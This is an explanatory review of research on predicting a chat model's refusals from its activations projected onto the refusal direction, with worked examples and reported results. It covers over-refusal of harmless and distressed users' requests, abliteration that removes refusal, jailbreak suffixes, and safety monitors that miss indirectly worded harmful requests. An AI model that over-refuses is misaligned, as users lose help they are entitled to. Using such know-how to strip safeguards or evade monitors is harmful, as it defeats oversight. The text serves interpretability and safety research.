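# Predicting refusal from a language model's projection onto the refusal direction

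## How a prompt is scored on the refusal direction

The refusal direction is a vector in the internal state of a chat language model. Researchers compute it by running the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, averaging the internal state over each set, and subtracting the harmless average from the harmful one. A model refuses when it declines a request, often with an apology. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but this training also tends to produce over-refusal, in which a model refuses a harmless request, usually one that resembles a harmful one.

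The refusal direction became well known because changing a model's internal state along it changes whether the model refuses. It can also be used to score a new prompt. The dot product of the prompt's internal state and the direction gives a single number, the projection, before the model has written anything. If the projection predicts refusal well, a developer can estimate how a model will treat a prompt without generating and grading a response. Models answer some harmful prompts and refuse some harmless ones, so the projection can predict refusal well but detect harmful prompts poorly, or the reverse.

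### Where the activation comes from

Nearly all chat models are transformers, which break text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keep a vector for each token, typically several thousand numbers long. The vector passes through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a mid-sized model, and each layer adds to it. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream, and its value at a given layer and token position is an activation. An activation can depend on earlier tokens but not later ones. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, and repeats.

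A chat template wraps the user's request in fixed formatting that separates the user's turns from the assistant's. The template adds post-instruction tokens after the request: a marker that ends the user's turn, a marker that opens the assistant's turn, and often a line break between them. The last of these tokens is at the prompt-final position, and the model computes its first output token from the residual stream there.

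*COSMIC* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for finding refusal directions automatically, gives the usual reason for reading activations at these tokens, which is that they carry relatively little of the request's subject matter and come when the model is preparing its first token. Another advantage is that the tokens are the same for every prompt, so any difference between two prompts' activations at the prompt-final position must come from what the user wrote.

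Experiments also support scoring the prompt at a post-instruction token. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), deleting the post-instruction tokens cut the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% in Llama-2-Chat-7B and from 96% to 58.9% in Llama-3-Instruct-8B. Refusal therefore seems to depend partly on those tokens, though both models still refused most harmful instructions without them. In the same experiments, activations at the last post-instruction token clustered by whether the model refused, while activations at the last token of the request clustered by whether the request was harmful. The difference of means at that earlier token gives the harmfulness direction, which is a separate vector from the refusal direction.

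By convention, the projection is measured at the last token of the prompt. The blog post that previewed the original work, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, reports that this works well for most models but that other end-of-prompt positions work better for some. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) uses the last token in Qwen3-8B but the fifth from the end in Llama-3.1-8B. Projections from different positions are different measurements, even when papers use the same name for them.

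### Building the direction

The construction that most later work copies or modifies comes from Arditi and colleagues (2024). They began with 128 harmful prompts from collections of harmful instructions such as AdvBench, and 128 harmless ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. They ran the model on each prompt and stored the activation at every layer and every post-instruction position. For each pairing of layer and position they then computed

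r = (mean activation on harmful prompts) − (mean activation on harmless prompts)

A model with 32 layers and five post-instruction tokens yields 160 such vectors, and each is a candidate.

To choose among the candidates, they measured how each vector changes the model's behavior on another 32 prompts of each class. Siu and colleagues, who use this procedure as a baseline, describe three tests. Ablating the vector, which means subtracting every activation's component along it throughout the model, should make the model comply with harmful prompts. Adding the vector should make the model refuse harmless ones. Ablation should also barely change the model's probabilities for the first output token on harmless prompts, which the procedure checks with the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. The procedure discards candidates that induce too little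 refusal or change these probabilities too much. From the rest, it selects the vector whose ablation most increases compliance with harmful prompts and divides it by its length to get the refusal direction.

The evidence suggests that samples of 128 are large enough to give a stable average, even for vectors with thousands of coordinates. The preview post used 512 prompts per class and found that 32 also gave good results. *RAS* (2026), which measures model safety using refusal directions, built the direction for a Llama model from five different prompt sets and compared the results pairwise. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and close to 0 for unrelated ones in a space this large, averaged 0.94 and never fell below 0.88. The directions agree closely, but a cosine of 0.89 still means an angle of about 27 degrees, which is enough to move a prompt near the threshold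 from one side to the other.

For forecasting, the choice of prompts in the two classes matters more than their number. In the original construction, the classes are harmful and harmless prompts, regardless of how the model responded. A well-trained model refuses most of the harmful prompts and answers nearly all of the harmless ones, so the two classes are close to refused and answered prompts. But the subtraction keeps every average difference between the sets, including differences in subject matter and in the harmfulness of the requests. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* calls the vectors refusal directions for convenience and allows that they may represent "harm" or "danger", or have no interpretable meaning.

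Several groups have since used the model's responses to help define the classes. Before averaging, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, removed harmful prompts that the model was unlikely to begin refusing. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* contrasts refused prompts with non-refused ones from BeaverTails, a safety dataset. *ALTSTEER* (2026), a method for steering models from flat refusals toward constructive alternatives, goes furthest by using harmful prompts for both classes, one set refused and the other answered, so that much of the contribution from harmfulness cancels in the subtraction.

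The ALTSTEER contrast should, in principle, predict refusal better. But it requires a model that answers a fair number of harmful prompts, and the prompts it answers are not a random sample of harmful prompts. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, found that models answer harmful requests far more often when the wording is indirect. A direction computed from refused and answered harmful prompts may therefore reflect blunt phrasing as well as refusal.

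The selection step chooses a candidate direction because removing it stops refusals, without testing how well its projection ranks prompts. The chosen direction might control refusal when an experimenter intervenes strongly on it, yet vary too little across natural prompts to predict refusal. Conversely, a direction might separate refused from answered prompts perfectly but be a by-product with no influence on the output. The preview post describes an earlier case in which harmfulness and refusal differed in a similar way. Zou and colleagues (2023) extracted harmfulness directions from Vicuna 13B that classified prompts accurately. Appending jailbreak suffixes, strings of text that induce a model to comply, lowered the refusal rate but left the classification almost unchanged, so the directions still detected harm but did not predict refusal.

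Siu and colleagues use another selection rule, which does not depend on the model's output. They pick the vector whose removal makes activations on harmful prompts most resemble those on harmless prompts, and whose addition does the reverse. This still tests the effect of an intervention. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) uses a rule closer to a criterion for forecasting refusal. It chooses the layer with the largest gap between the mean projection of refused harmful prompts and that of answered benign ones. This rule ignores spread, so it can select a layer with a wide gap between two scattered groups even when another layer has a narrower gap between compact groups that overlap less.

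*EmoRSS* (2026), a study of over-refusal in emotional requests, instead trains a probe, a simple linear classifier, to tell refused from answered requests, and uses the probe's weights as the direction. Prompts can be projected onto this direction as usual, but it is not a difference of means. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026), a study of how models respond to disclosures of suicidal thoughts, keeps the harmful and harmless classes but always uses each model's middle layer. This may reduce accuracy, but it avoids inflating the reported accuracy by picking the layer that gives the best results.

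### From activation to score

The projection is the dot product of h, the activation of the prompt under test, and r̂, the refusal direction at the same layer and position. The dot product is the sum of the products of the two vectors' corresponding coordinates.

p = h · r̂

Consider a toy model whose activations have three coordinates, with a mean of (4, 1, 0) for harmful prompts and (1, 1, 4) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 0, −4), which has length 5, so the refusal direction is (0.6, 0, −0.8). The harmful mean projects to 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 and the harmless mean to 0.6 − 3.2 = −2.6. The midpoint of these projections is −0.1. A new prompt with activation (3, 2, 1) projects to 1.8 − 0.8 = 1.0. If the midpoint is the threshold above which we predict refusal, we predict that the model will refuse this prompt.

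The arithmetic shows only that the new prompt lies nearer to the harmful average than to the harmless one along the refusal direction. Using this result to predict refusal assumes that the model refuses prompts on the harmful side, which has to be tested empirically.

The projection keeps the size of the activation along the direction and discards everything perpendicular to it. Cosine similarity divides the projection by the length of the whole activation:

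c = (h · r̂) / ‖h‖

It therefore keeps the angle and discards the size. The standardized projection places the raw value on the scale of ordinary prompts,

z = (p − m) / s

where m is the mean projection of ordinary prompts and s their standard deviation (SD). The table applies all of these formulas to four toy activations, supposing that ordinary prompts have a mean of −2.0 and an SD of 1.5.

| Activation | Projection | Cosine similarity | Standardized projection |
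|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 2, 1) | 1.0 | 0.27 | 2.0 |
| (6, 4, 2) | 2.0 | 0.27 | 2.7 |
| (3, 20, 1) | 1.0 | 0.05 | 2.0 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1.7 |

Doubling the activation from (3, 2, 1) to (6, 4, 2) doubles the projection but doesn't change the cosine. Raising the middle coordinate from 2 to 20 lowers the cosine to 0.05 but leaves the projection at 1.0. The two measures can also rank two activations differently. Compared with (1, 0, 0), (3, 2, 1) is more likely to be a refusal by projection but less likely by cosine. Results obtained with cosine scores, such as those in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, therefore may not hold for projections.

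Siu and colleagues prefer cosine similarity for comparing activations because it responds to the direction of a shift and ignores its strength. They add that it needs no particular choice of origin. That claim seems wrong for scoring a single prompt, because the angle between an activation and a fixed direction depends on the origin. Adding the same constant vector to every activation would change the cosines unevenly and could reorder the prompts. It would change every projection by the same amount, leaving the standardized projections unchanged.

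One coordinate can dominate a real activation, as in the toy activation (3, 20, 1). *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that one coordinate holds 59% of all activation variance in Qwen2.5-7B and 32% in Llama-3.1-8B, while the largest in OLMo-3 holds 1.4%. A coordinate that large can strongly affect an activation's length, and therefore its cosine, even though it may have nothing to do with refusal. It can also affect the projection, because a small relative difference between the class means in that coordinate can tilt the refusal direction toward it. To correct for this, the paper divides every coordinate by its SD before computing any geometry. Goel and colleagues instead mask the five coordinates with the largest average magnitude when they build the direction and when they project onto it, but not during ordinary text generation.

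Raw projections have no natural unit, and a value of 1.0 may be high at one layer but unremarkable at another. This is the main reason to standardize them. Karne standardized projections for Gemma-4-31B-IT, using a refusal direction from 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts over eight layers. The standard deviation (SD) came from 10,000 benign prompts in WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The top 1% of those prompts began at 3.44 SD, compared with 2.33 in a normal distribution. Benign prompts therefore appear to have a long upper tail on the refusal direction, and a normal table would understate how often they reach high values. *EmoRSS* also divides by the SD over regular requests but does not describe subtracting their mean. Without that subtraction, differences between prompts still have a common unit, but a score of zero does not indicate a typical prompt.

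Standardizing the scores at a given layer with one mean and one SD makes them easier to compare across models and layers. It doesn't change the order of prompts within that layer or add information about refusal.

### What counts as a refusal

Predicting refusal requires a rule for deciding which responses count as refusals, and researchers use several. The easiest is to search the response for stock phrases. The original preview post counts a response as a refusal if it contains any phrase from a list that includes "I'm sorry" and "As an AI assistant". This rule wrongly counts responses that apologize and then comply, and it misses refusals that use none of the listed phrases.

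A still cheaper method needs no response. The model's probabilities for its first output token already show whether it is likely to open with a word typical of refusals. Wang and colleagues turn this into a refusal score:

refusal score = log(total probability of refusal tokens) − log(total probability of all other tokens)

If tokens such as "Sorry" and "I" hold 80% of the probability, the score is log(0.8) − log(0.2), or about 1.4 with natural logarithms. The score is zero at 50% and negative below that. Wang and colleagues dropped harmful prompts with negative scores from their averages.

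*Do Stop Me Now* (2025), which detects boilerplate responses from a single generation step, describes the summed probability of refusal tokens as an efficient proxy but notes that someone must compile the token list by hand. Siu and colleagues give examples of how the proxy fails. A response that opens "I can do that!" complies despite beginning with a refusal token, and one that opens "Here's why I cannot help" refuses despite beginning with a harmless one. Matching this proxy is also an easier test for the projection than matching what the model goes on to write, because the projection at the prompt-final position and the first-token probabilities come from the same residual stream, some layers apart.

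More recent work mostly uses a second language model, a judge, to label the response. The label categories determine what is being predicted. Goel and colleagues have the judge distinguish explicit refusal from deferral, where a referral or disclaimer replaces any real engagement, and from generic non-engagement. A reply that gives a suicidal user only a hotline number is not an explicit refusal, but it counts under the broader category of "any refusal". They test the projection against both definitions, using engaged responses as the comparison in each case. Karne labels responses as complied, refused or deflected, where a deflection engages with the request but delivers nothing usable, and counts only compliance as an answer.

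Judges also make mistakes. When two people relabeled 300 of Karne's responses, they agreed almost perfectly with each other (a kappa of 0.95, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement) but only moderately with the judge (0.60 and 0.63). Their refusal labels matched the judge's nearly exactly, so that label is dependable in this data. The boundary between deflection and compliance is less clear, since most of the disagreement was over responses that the judge labeled as deflections and the people labeled as compliance.

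All of these methods label a single response, but a model can respond differently to the same prompt if it is sampled again. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) sampled models repeatedly with different random seeds. At temperature 1.0, where tokens are drawn from the model's unscaled probabilities, 12–24% of prompts flipped between refusal and compliance, depending on the model. At temperature 0, where the model always takes the most likely token, 5–12% still flipped. Some of the flips at temperature 0 were due to judge error, which accounted for at least 9 of the 81 flips in Qwen 2.5.

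The activation at the prompt's final position is computed before sampling starts, so every sample from a prompt has the same projection, apart from tiny numerical differences. Like any forecast made from the prompt alone, the projection can at best predict how often the model will refuse, not which samples will be refusals.

Researchers who sample several responses per prompt must decide how to combine the results. Karne draws eight responses and counts the prompt as answered if the model complies in at least one. A prompt that the model refuses seven times out of eight therefore counts as answered, though a majority vote would count it as refused, and its projection is the same under either rule. Karne's rule suits someone worried about a persistent attacker, who needs only one success, while a majority vote better reflects what an ordinary user who asks once would experience.

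A commercial system can block a prompt before it reaches the model, and no projection from the model's activations can account for that kind of refusal. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) counts a refusal only when two judges from different model families agree. Of 7,664 screening prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, a separate input classifier stopped 794, and the model itself wrote 790 refusals. The classifier therefore produced about half of what a user would experience as refusal.

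### Measuring the quality of a forecast

Suppose a model refuses three prompts with projections of 3.1, 1.4 and 0.2, and answers three others with projections of 1.0, −0.5 and −2.0. With a threshold of 0.5, we predict refusal for the prompts at 3.1, 1.4 and 1.0. This correctly predicts two of the three refusals, a recall of 67%, and wrongly flags one of the three answered prompts, a false-positive rate of 33%. Raising the threshold to 1.2 removes the false positive without lowering recall, but raising it to 2.0 lowers recall to 33%.

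The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures ranking without a threshold. It is the probability that a random refused prompt has a higher projection than a random answered prompt. The six prompts form nine pairs of a refused and an answered prompt. The refused prompt has the higher projection in every pair except one, where it has 0.2 and the answered prompt has 1.0, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A value of 0.5 is chance level, and 1.0 is perfect ranking. Because only order matters, raw and standardized projections at the same layer have the same AUROC.

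A monitor can have a high AUROC and still miss most harmful requests at a strict threshold. One of Karne's monitors was a linear probe on the activations of Gemma-4-31B-IT, used to tell harmful requests from benign prompts. On indirectly worded harmful requests, it had an AUROC of 0.91 but caught only 43% of them at a threshold that flagged 1% of the benign prompts. AUROC counts every benign prompt that a harmful request outscores, including the thousands that are obviously harmless, whereas the 1% threshold requires the request to outscore 99% of the benign prompts.

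Both measures also depend on which prompts are in each class. The AUROC of 0.91 compares harmful requests with benign ones, so it measures harm detection. A test of refusal prediction has to compare refused prompts with answered ones, and this comparison is harder when the answered prompts include harmful requests. A false-positive rate is hard to interpret without knowing what is in the negative class, the prompts that should not be flagged. The rate can differ even between two sets of ordinary prompts. Karne set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of the WildChat prompts, but at the same thresholds the monitors flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of benign prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large collection of real conversations.

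## Tests on clearly harmful and clearly harmless prompts

The simplest test of the projection is whether it ranks clearly harmful prompts above clearly harmless ones. In the small chat models tested so far, it does so almost perfectly, which makes it a good detector of the harmful requests in standard datasets. The result is much weaker evidence that the projection predicts refusal, because chat models refuse nearly all of the harmful prompts in these datasets and answer nearly all of the harmless ones. A score that tracked harm would therefore pass the test as well as one that tracked refusal.

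### How well the refusal direction separates the classes

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports the most detailed test. It covers four families of small models (Qwen2.5, Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3), mostly with about a billion parameters or fewer. Each family includes a base model, which has learned only to continue text, a chat model, and an "abliterated" copy of the chat model, with weights edited to remove refusal. The prompts come from five sources.

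| Source | Type of prompt | Fitting | Validation | Evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | Harmful | 100 | 50 | 370 |
| HarmBench | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| JailbreakBench | Harmful | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Alpaca | Harmless | 100 | 50 | 500 |
| XSTest | Harmless but worded like harmful prompts | 0 | 0 | 250 |

The fitting prompts determine the direction and the validation prompts determine the layer. All reported results come from the evaluation prompts. Three of the sources for these prompts play no part in choosing the direction or the layer.

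Llorente-Saguer computed a refusal direction for each of the four chat models at the final position of the prompt, using the difference-of-means method from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024). The AUROC for separating harmful from harmless prompts was 0.990 in Qwen2.5, 0.986 in Qwen3.5, 0.998 in Llama-3.2 and 0.989 in Gemma-3, with a mean of 0.991. At that mean, the harmless prompt would have the higher projection in about 4,500 of the evaluation set's 502,500 pairs of one harmful and one harmless prompt.

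The 0.991 figure may be optimistic for two reasons. First, the study chose each layer by how well the projection separated the validation prompts. A direction chosen by its effect on refusal, as in the original procedure, might separate the classes less well. Second, 55% of the harmful evaluation prompts and two-thirds of the harmless ones come from the two sources used for fitting.

Most of the study concerns a different direction, computed from the request's tokens. The procedure takes the largest value of each residual-stream coordinate across all tokens of the prompt, then fits a direction to the resulting vectors. This request-token direction also differs from the harmfulness direction, which comes from only the request's last token. Llorente-Saguer used the request-token direction for the main analysis because base models have no chat template and therefore no post-instruction tokens.

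The request-token direction separated harmful from harmless prompts slightly better on familiar sources than on new ones. Averaged over the twelve models, its AUROC against Alpaca was 0.992 for AdvBench, the familiar source, 0.961 for HarmBench and 0.962 for JailbreakBench. Even with a high AUROC, a direction can miss many harmful prompts at a strict threshold. The evidence on larger models also concerns the request-token direction, whose AUROC stayed between about 0.98 and 0.995 in Qwen3.5 models of 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters.

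### Punctuation and wording

Some differences between two prompt sets are trivial. In Llorente-Saguer's data, every AdvBench prompt ended in a full stop, while only 0.1% of the Alpaca prompts ended in any punctuation. A classifier that looked only at the final punctuation reached an AUROC above 0.99, about the same as the refusal direction. Llorente-Saguer therefore stripped the final punctuation from all prompts before computing any activations.

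If the punctuation had stayed in, a direction fitted to AdvBench and Alpaca could have mostly detected full stops and still scored well on new prompts from those two sources. Reading the activation after the request doesn't prevent this, because the model can carry information forward from the full stop. The withheld sources offer a further check, because the HarmBench and JailbreakBench prompts didn't end in punctuation and a full-stop detector would have failed on them.

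It is unclear how many earlier results this confound affects. Arditi and colleagues drew their harmful prompts from AdvBench and two other collections, and printed five of them as a random sample. None of the five ends in a full stop, whereas two of the five Alpaca prompts printed beside them do. The pattern may depend on which copy of a dataset researchers download and how they clean it. Researchers still pair AdvBench with Alpaca. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026), for example, computes its refusal direction from 450 prompts from each. Anyone who uses the two sets together should check how the prompts end.

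Even without punctuation, harmful and harmless prompts differ in vocabulary and phrasing. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested how well these differences alone separate the prompts. They trained a naive Bayes classifier, which sees only how often words and short word sequences occur, on pairs of standard harmful and harmless datasets. Its accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% and exceeded 95% for most pairs. Classifiers trained on the models' last-layer activations did slightly better, at over 98%. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* likewise cautions that its own probes may separate prompts in early layers by surface features of the text, because the prompts came from different datasets and differed in vocabulary.

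To test what the activation classifiers had learned, Wang, Wei and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite the harmful prompts as harmless ones with the same structure, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The classifiers correctly labeled only 8% to 37% of these rewrites as harmless. When GPT-4o then paraphrased the same harmless content into different sentence forms, accuracy rose to between 83% and 100%. The classifiers had evidently relied heavily on the form of the request.

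The same classifiers also did badly on harmful prompts from new sources. Those trained to distinguish the ForbiddenQuestions dataset from Alpaca reached about 99% accuracy on held-out prompts from the same pair, but classified only 0.4% to 15% of AdvBench prompts as harmful. These results seem to conflict with the small losses that Llorente-Saguer found on HarmBench and JailbreakBench. The measure probably explains part of the difference, because accuracy depends on a fixed threshold. If all scores from a new source shift downward, accuracy can collapse even if the ranking of prompts is preserved. The training data probably matters too. A classifier trained on forbidden questions and everyday instructions can succeed by telling questions from commands, and would then classify AdvBench's commands as harmless. Moving from AdvBench to HarmBench involves no such change of form, which makes it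 an easier test.

Neither study measured the refusal direction on harmless rewrites of harmful prompts. The classifiers in *False Sense of Security* could use any combination of coordinates, and a difference of means might depend less or more on phrasing than they did. A high projection on "How to make a bread" would wrongly indicate harm and, presumably, wrongly predict refusal.

### Two directions that both work

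Harmful and harmless prompts differ along more than one direction. Llorente-Saguer compared the refusal direction with a request-token direction fitted to the same chat-formatted prompts. The two separated the classes about equally well, with mean AUROCs of 0.991 and 0.990, but the angle between them averaged 73 degrees (a cosine similarity of about 0.3). That average is for the layer chosen for the request-token direction, where the angle ranged from 63 to 78 degrees across models. At the layer chosen for the refusal direction, the average was 75 degrees.

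Very different directions can each separate harmful prompts from harmless ones. Suppose activations have two coordinates, with harmful prompts clustered tightly around (4, 4) and harmless ones clustered tightly around (0, 0). Either coordinate alone separates the classes perfectly, even though the two axes are perpendicular. Separating the classes along one direction therefore shows that they differ along it, but not whether they also differ along others.

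The two directions in the study differ in fitting method as well as position, because an optimizer adjusted the request-token direction to raise its AUROC. This adjustment is unlikely to explain the angle between them, since it moved the direction by only 9 degrees on average in a related comparison on prompts without chat formatting.

Each direction also separates harmful from harmless prompts on the other's activations. The request-token direction had a mean AUROC of 0.983 at the prompt-final position, and the refusal direction had a mean of 0.940 on the pooled request tokens. One random direction per model scored between 0.54 and 0.74 on pooled tokens from unformatted prompts, after the study reversed the sign of any that ranked the classes backwards. The refusal direction scores far higher, but the random scores show that these prompt sets differ widely.

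Llorente-Saguer also subtracted the refusal direction from the activations and fitted a new direction to what remained. This changed AUROC by at most 0.02 on the pooled request tokens, but at the prompt-final position it lowered AUROC from about 0.99 to between 0.60 and 0.81. The lower end of that range is uncertain because the paper gives both 0.601 and 0.813 for Llama-3.2, apparently from the same procedure. With either value, some information about harm remains at the prompt-final position after the refusal direction is removed.

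The angle probably also varies with depth. *HARC* (2026), a study of how models represent harmfulness and refusal, compared the two directions at each layer of Llama-3.1-8B. Their cosine similarity peaked around layer 12 and fell through the late layers. The angle of 73 degrees is thus a measurement at particular layers of particular small models.

These results make it doubtful that either direction is the variable the model uses to recognize harm or decide whether to refuse. Llorente-Saguer also concludes that a fitted direction shows where one way of reading the activations separates the classes. Finding the variable the model uses requires changing the activations and observing how the model's behavior changes.

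### Why the label can pass for the response

A direction that measured harm perfectly, without relying on punctuation or phrasing, might not predict refusal. Standard prompt sets are poorly suited to testing this. Arditi and colleagues found that chat models refuse nearly all harmful requests and typically do not refuse harmless ones, so a direction that measured only harm would also appear to predict refusal.

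Suppose a model responds to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts as follows.

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 98 | 2 |
| Harmless | 1 | 99 |

Suppose a score ranks every harmful prompt above every harmless one but contains no information about which prompts within each set the model will refuse. Its AUROC for harm is 1.0. Its AUROC for refusal comes from comparing each of the 99 refused prompts with each of the 101 answered ones, which gives 9,999 pairs. In 9,702 pairs, the refused prompt is harmful and the answered one is harmless, so the score ranks them all correctly. In another 295, both prompts come from the same set, and the score ranks half of them correctly by chance. It ranks the remaining two incorrectly. The AUROC for refusal is therefore 0.985, even though the score contains no information about refusal beyond its association with harm.

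Conversely, a score that ranks every refused prompt above every answered one, and otherwise ignores harm, has an AUROC of 0.985 for harm. We would therefore expect an AUROC of about 0.99 on prompts like these from a good harm detector, a good refusal predictor or some mixture of the two. Collecting the model's responses wouldn't help much to distinguish these possibilities, because the harm label and the response disagree on only three of the 200 prompts.

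Some experiments exclude even the few prompts whose label and response don't match. Arditi and colleagues filtered their validation and test sets with the first-token refusal score, dropping harmful prompts that the model seemed likely to answer and harmless ones that it seemed likely to refuse. This is reasonable for testing whether an intervention reverses the model's usual behavior. But because the label and the predicted response always match after filtering, the remaining prompts can't be used to determine which of the two a projection follows.

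Llorente-Saguer collected no responses, so the mean AUROC of 0.991 measures only harm detection. The four models' refusal rates on the evaluation prompts are unknown, and it would be risky to assume they match those of larger models. Not all chat models refuse reliably. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, excluded Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 from their experiments because it refused only 16% to 18% of AdvBench prompts. For such a model, a score that perfectly separated AdvBench from Alpaca would predict far too many refusals.

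### Harm is readable in models that do not refuse

Another way to distinguish harm from refusal is to test models that have lost refusal or never learned it. If harmful prompts can still be separated from harmless ones in these models, the separation cannot depend on an upcoming refusal. The table gives Llorente-Saguer's AUROCs for harmful against harmless prompts. All of them use a request-token direction fitted separately to each model, computed as a plain difference of means on prompts without chat formatting.

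| Family | Base | Chat | Abliterated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | 0.974 | 0.975 | 0.961 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.987 | 0.964 | 0.958 |
| Llama-3.2 | 0.974 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| Gemma-3 | 0.969 | 0.979 | 0.977 |

The paper reports that the abliterated models match their chat counterparts to within 0.003, but its per-model results show gaps of up to 0.014 in this table and up to 0.007 for the optimized version of the direction. These differences are still small, and harmfulness is still easy to detect from the request's tokens after refusal is removed.

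The result does not hold for the refusal direction. Abliteration edits the weights so that the model can no longer write along that direction. If the edit is complete, every prompt's projection onto it is near zero, so the projection cannot rank prompts. A monitor that used the original refusal direction would lose its signal in an abliterated model, while one that used the request-token direction would keep flagging harmful prompts that the model may well answer.

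Directions computed from base models, before chat training, also mostly transfer to chat models. In three of the four families, the base model's request-token direction separated the chat model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts with an AUROC at most 0.010 below that of the chat model's own direction. In Gemma-3, the AUROC was 0.922 with the base model's direction, compared with 0.979 with the chat model's own.

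*Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) reports, however, that Qwen's base models already refuse to a substantial degree before instruction tuning, and suggests that their training text included relevant examples. The Llama and Gemma base models may therefore be better examples of models without refusal, though the study did not check their responses either.

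Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in larger models, using trained probes rather than refusal or request-token directions. Probes on three base models separated harmful from benign prompts with AUROCs of 0.907 to 0.944, compared with 0.946 to 0.976 for the chat models built from them. A classifier using only word counts scored 0.834 to 0.846 on the same task. Most of the separation was therefore present before chat training, which added a little, and vocabulary alone could account for much of it. The researchers also fine-tuned six chat models on 100 harmful examples each, which nearly eliminated refusal. Probes trained before the fine-tuning still separated harmful from benign prompts afterward, with AUROCs of 0.750 to 0.995.

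Arditi and colleagues report in an appendix that base models also express the refusal direction computed from their chat versions. Chat training may therefore have attached refusal to a direction that already distinguished harmful from harmless prompts. If so, a high projection leads to refusal only in a model that has been trained to refuse in response to it.

An informal forum study of nine models, from the 82-million-parameter DistilGPT-2 to Llama-3.1-8B, also found similar results for base and chat models. Its author derived a direction from pairs of refusing and complying phrases, such as "I can't" and "Of course", and used it to rank the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Each model's ranking agreed closely with the consensus of the other eight (mean AUROC 0.963), and base models that rarely refuse gave nearly the same rankings as chat models. Because every ranked prompt was harmful,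 the AUROC measures agreement between models and does not directly measure how well the direction detects harm or predicts refusal.

The author then scored 20 sets of matched sentences that varied in content and grammatical form. One set, for example, contained a request for a bomb tutorial, a request for a candle tutorial, and statements describing each object. Whether a sentence was a command or a statement affected the score about eight times as much as whether its content was harmful. This direction comes from different phrases than the usual refusal direction and uses activations averaged over all tokens, so the result may not apply to projections onto the usual direction. But it suggests that the nine models may have agreed mainly about how the requests were phrased.

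## Tests against the responses models gave

When every prompt in a test is harmful, a score based only on the harm label would have an AUROC of 0.5 for refusal, so anything higher must come from other differences among the prompts. Goel and colleagues ran this kind of test on posts from people in distress, and Karne ran it on harmful requests in several wordings. In most of these comparisons, refused prompts had clearly higher projections onto the refusal direction, but accuracy depended heavily on the model and on what counted as a refusal.

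### Disclosures of suicidal thoughts

Goel and colleagues collected 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch, a Reddit support forum. They took another 1,500 from SH-Detection, a set of social media posts labeled for self-harm, and 243 from X-Sensitive, a similar set from X. Most such posts express distress and don't ask for harmful help, but some models decline to engage with them. The researchers gave each model a post with a short instruction to respond with kindness and helpful information.

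The refusal direction came from 255 harmful and 255 harmless instructions on other subjects. The researchers had removed the five harmful ones that mentioned suicide or self-harm, so the direction could not have picked up the topic from them. On similar held-out instructions, it separated harmful from harmless with an AUROC of 0.97 to 1.00 in all six models tested. The researchers then tested how well it predicted whether the models refused the posts, leaving out garbled or otherwise unusable responses.

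Only Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.1-8B refused often enough to give results on all three datasets.

| Model | Dataset | Explicit refusals | AUROC, explicit | All refusals | AUROC, all | AUROC, non-explicit (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | Reddit | 139 | 0.90 | 323 | 0.74 | 0.62 |
| Phi-4-mini | SH-Detection | 213 | 0.85 | 313 | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| Phi-4-mini | X-Sensitive | 47 | 0.73 | 69 | 0.68 | 0.57 |
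| Llama-3.1-8B | Reddit | 83 | 0.93 | 194 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | SH-Detection | 92 | 0.88 | 142 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | X-Sensitive | 33 | 0.88 | 46 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

The AUROC for explicit refusals was 0.73 to 0.90 in Phi-4-mini and 0.88 to 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. It was lower in every case when the researchers also counted deferrals and generic non-engagement.

The last column shows how well the projection predicts these non-explicit refusals on their own. Both published AUROCs use the same engaged posts for comparison, so the figure for all refusals is an average over explicit and non-explicit ones, weighted by their numbers. For Phi-4-mini on Reddit, the 184 non-explicit refusals must therefore have an AUROC of

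(323 × 0.74 − 139 × 0.90) / 184 ≈ 0.62

In Phi-4-mini, the projection is only slightly better than chance at predicting non-explicit refusals. It could help a developer estimate how often the model will tell distressed users that it can't help them, but it would miss many of the cases where they get only a hotline number. The projection predicts non-explicit refusals better in Llama-3.1-8B, at 0.74 to 0.86. It may predict explicit refusals better than non-explicit ones because models usually refuse harmful instructions outright, so a direction built from those instructions may mostly reflect outright refusal.

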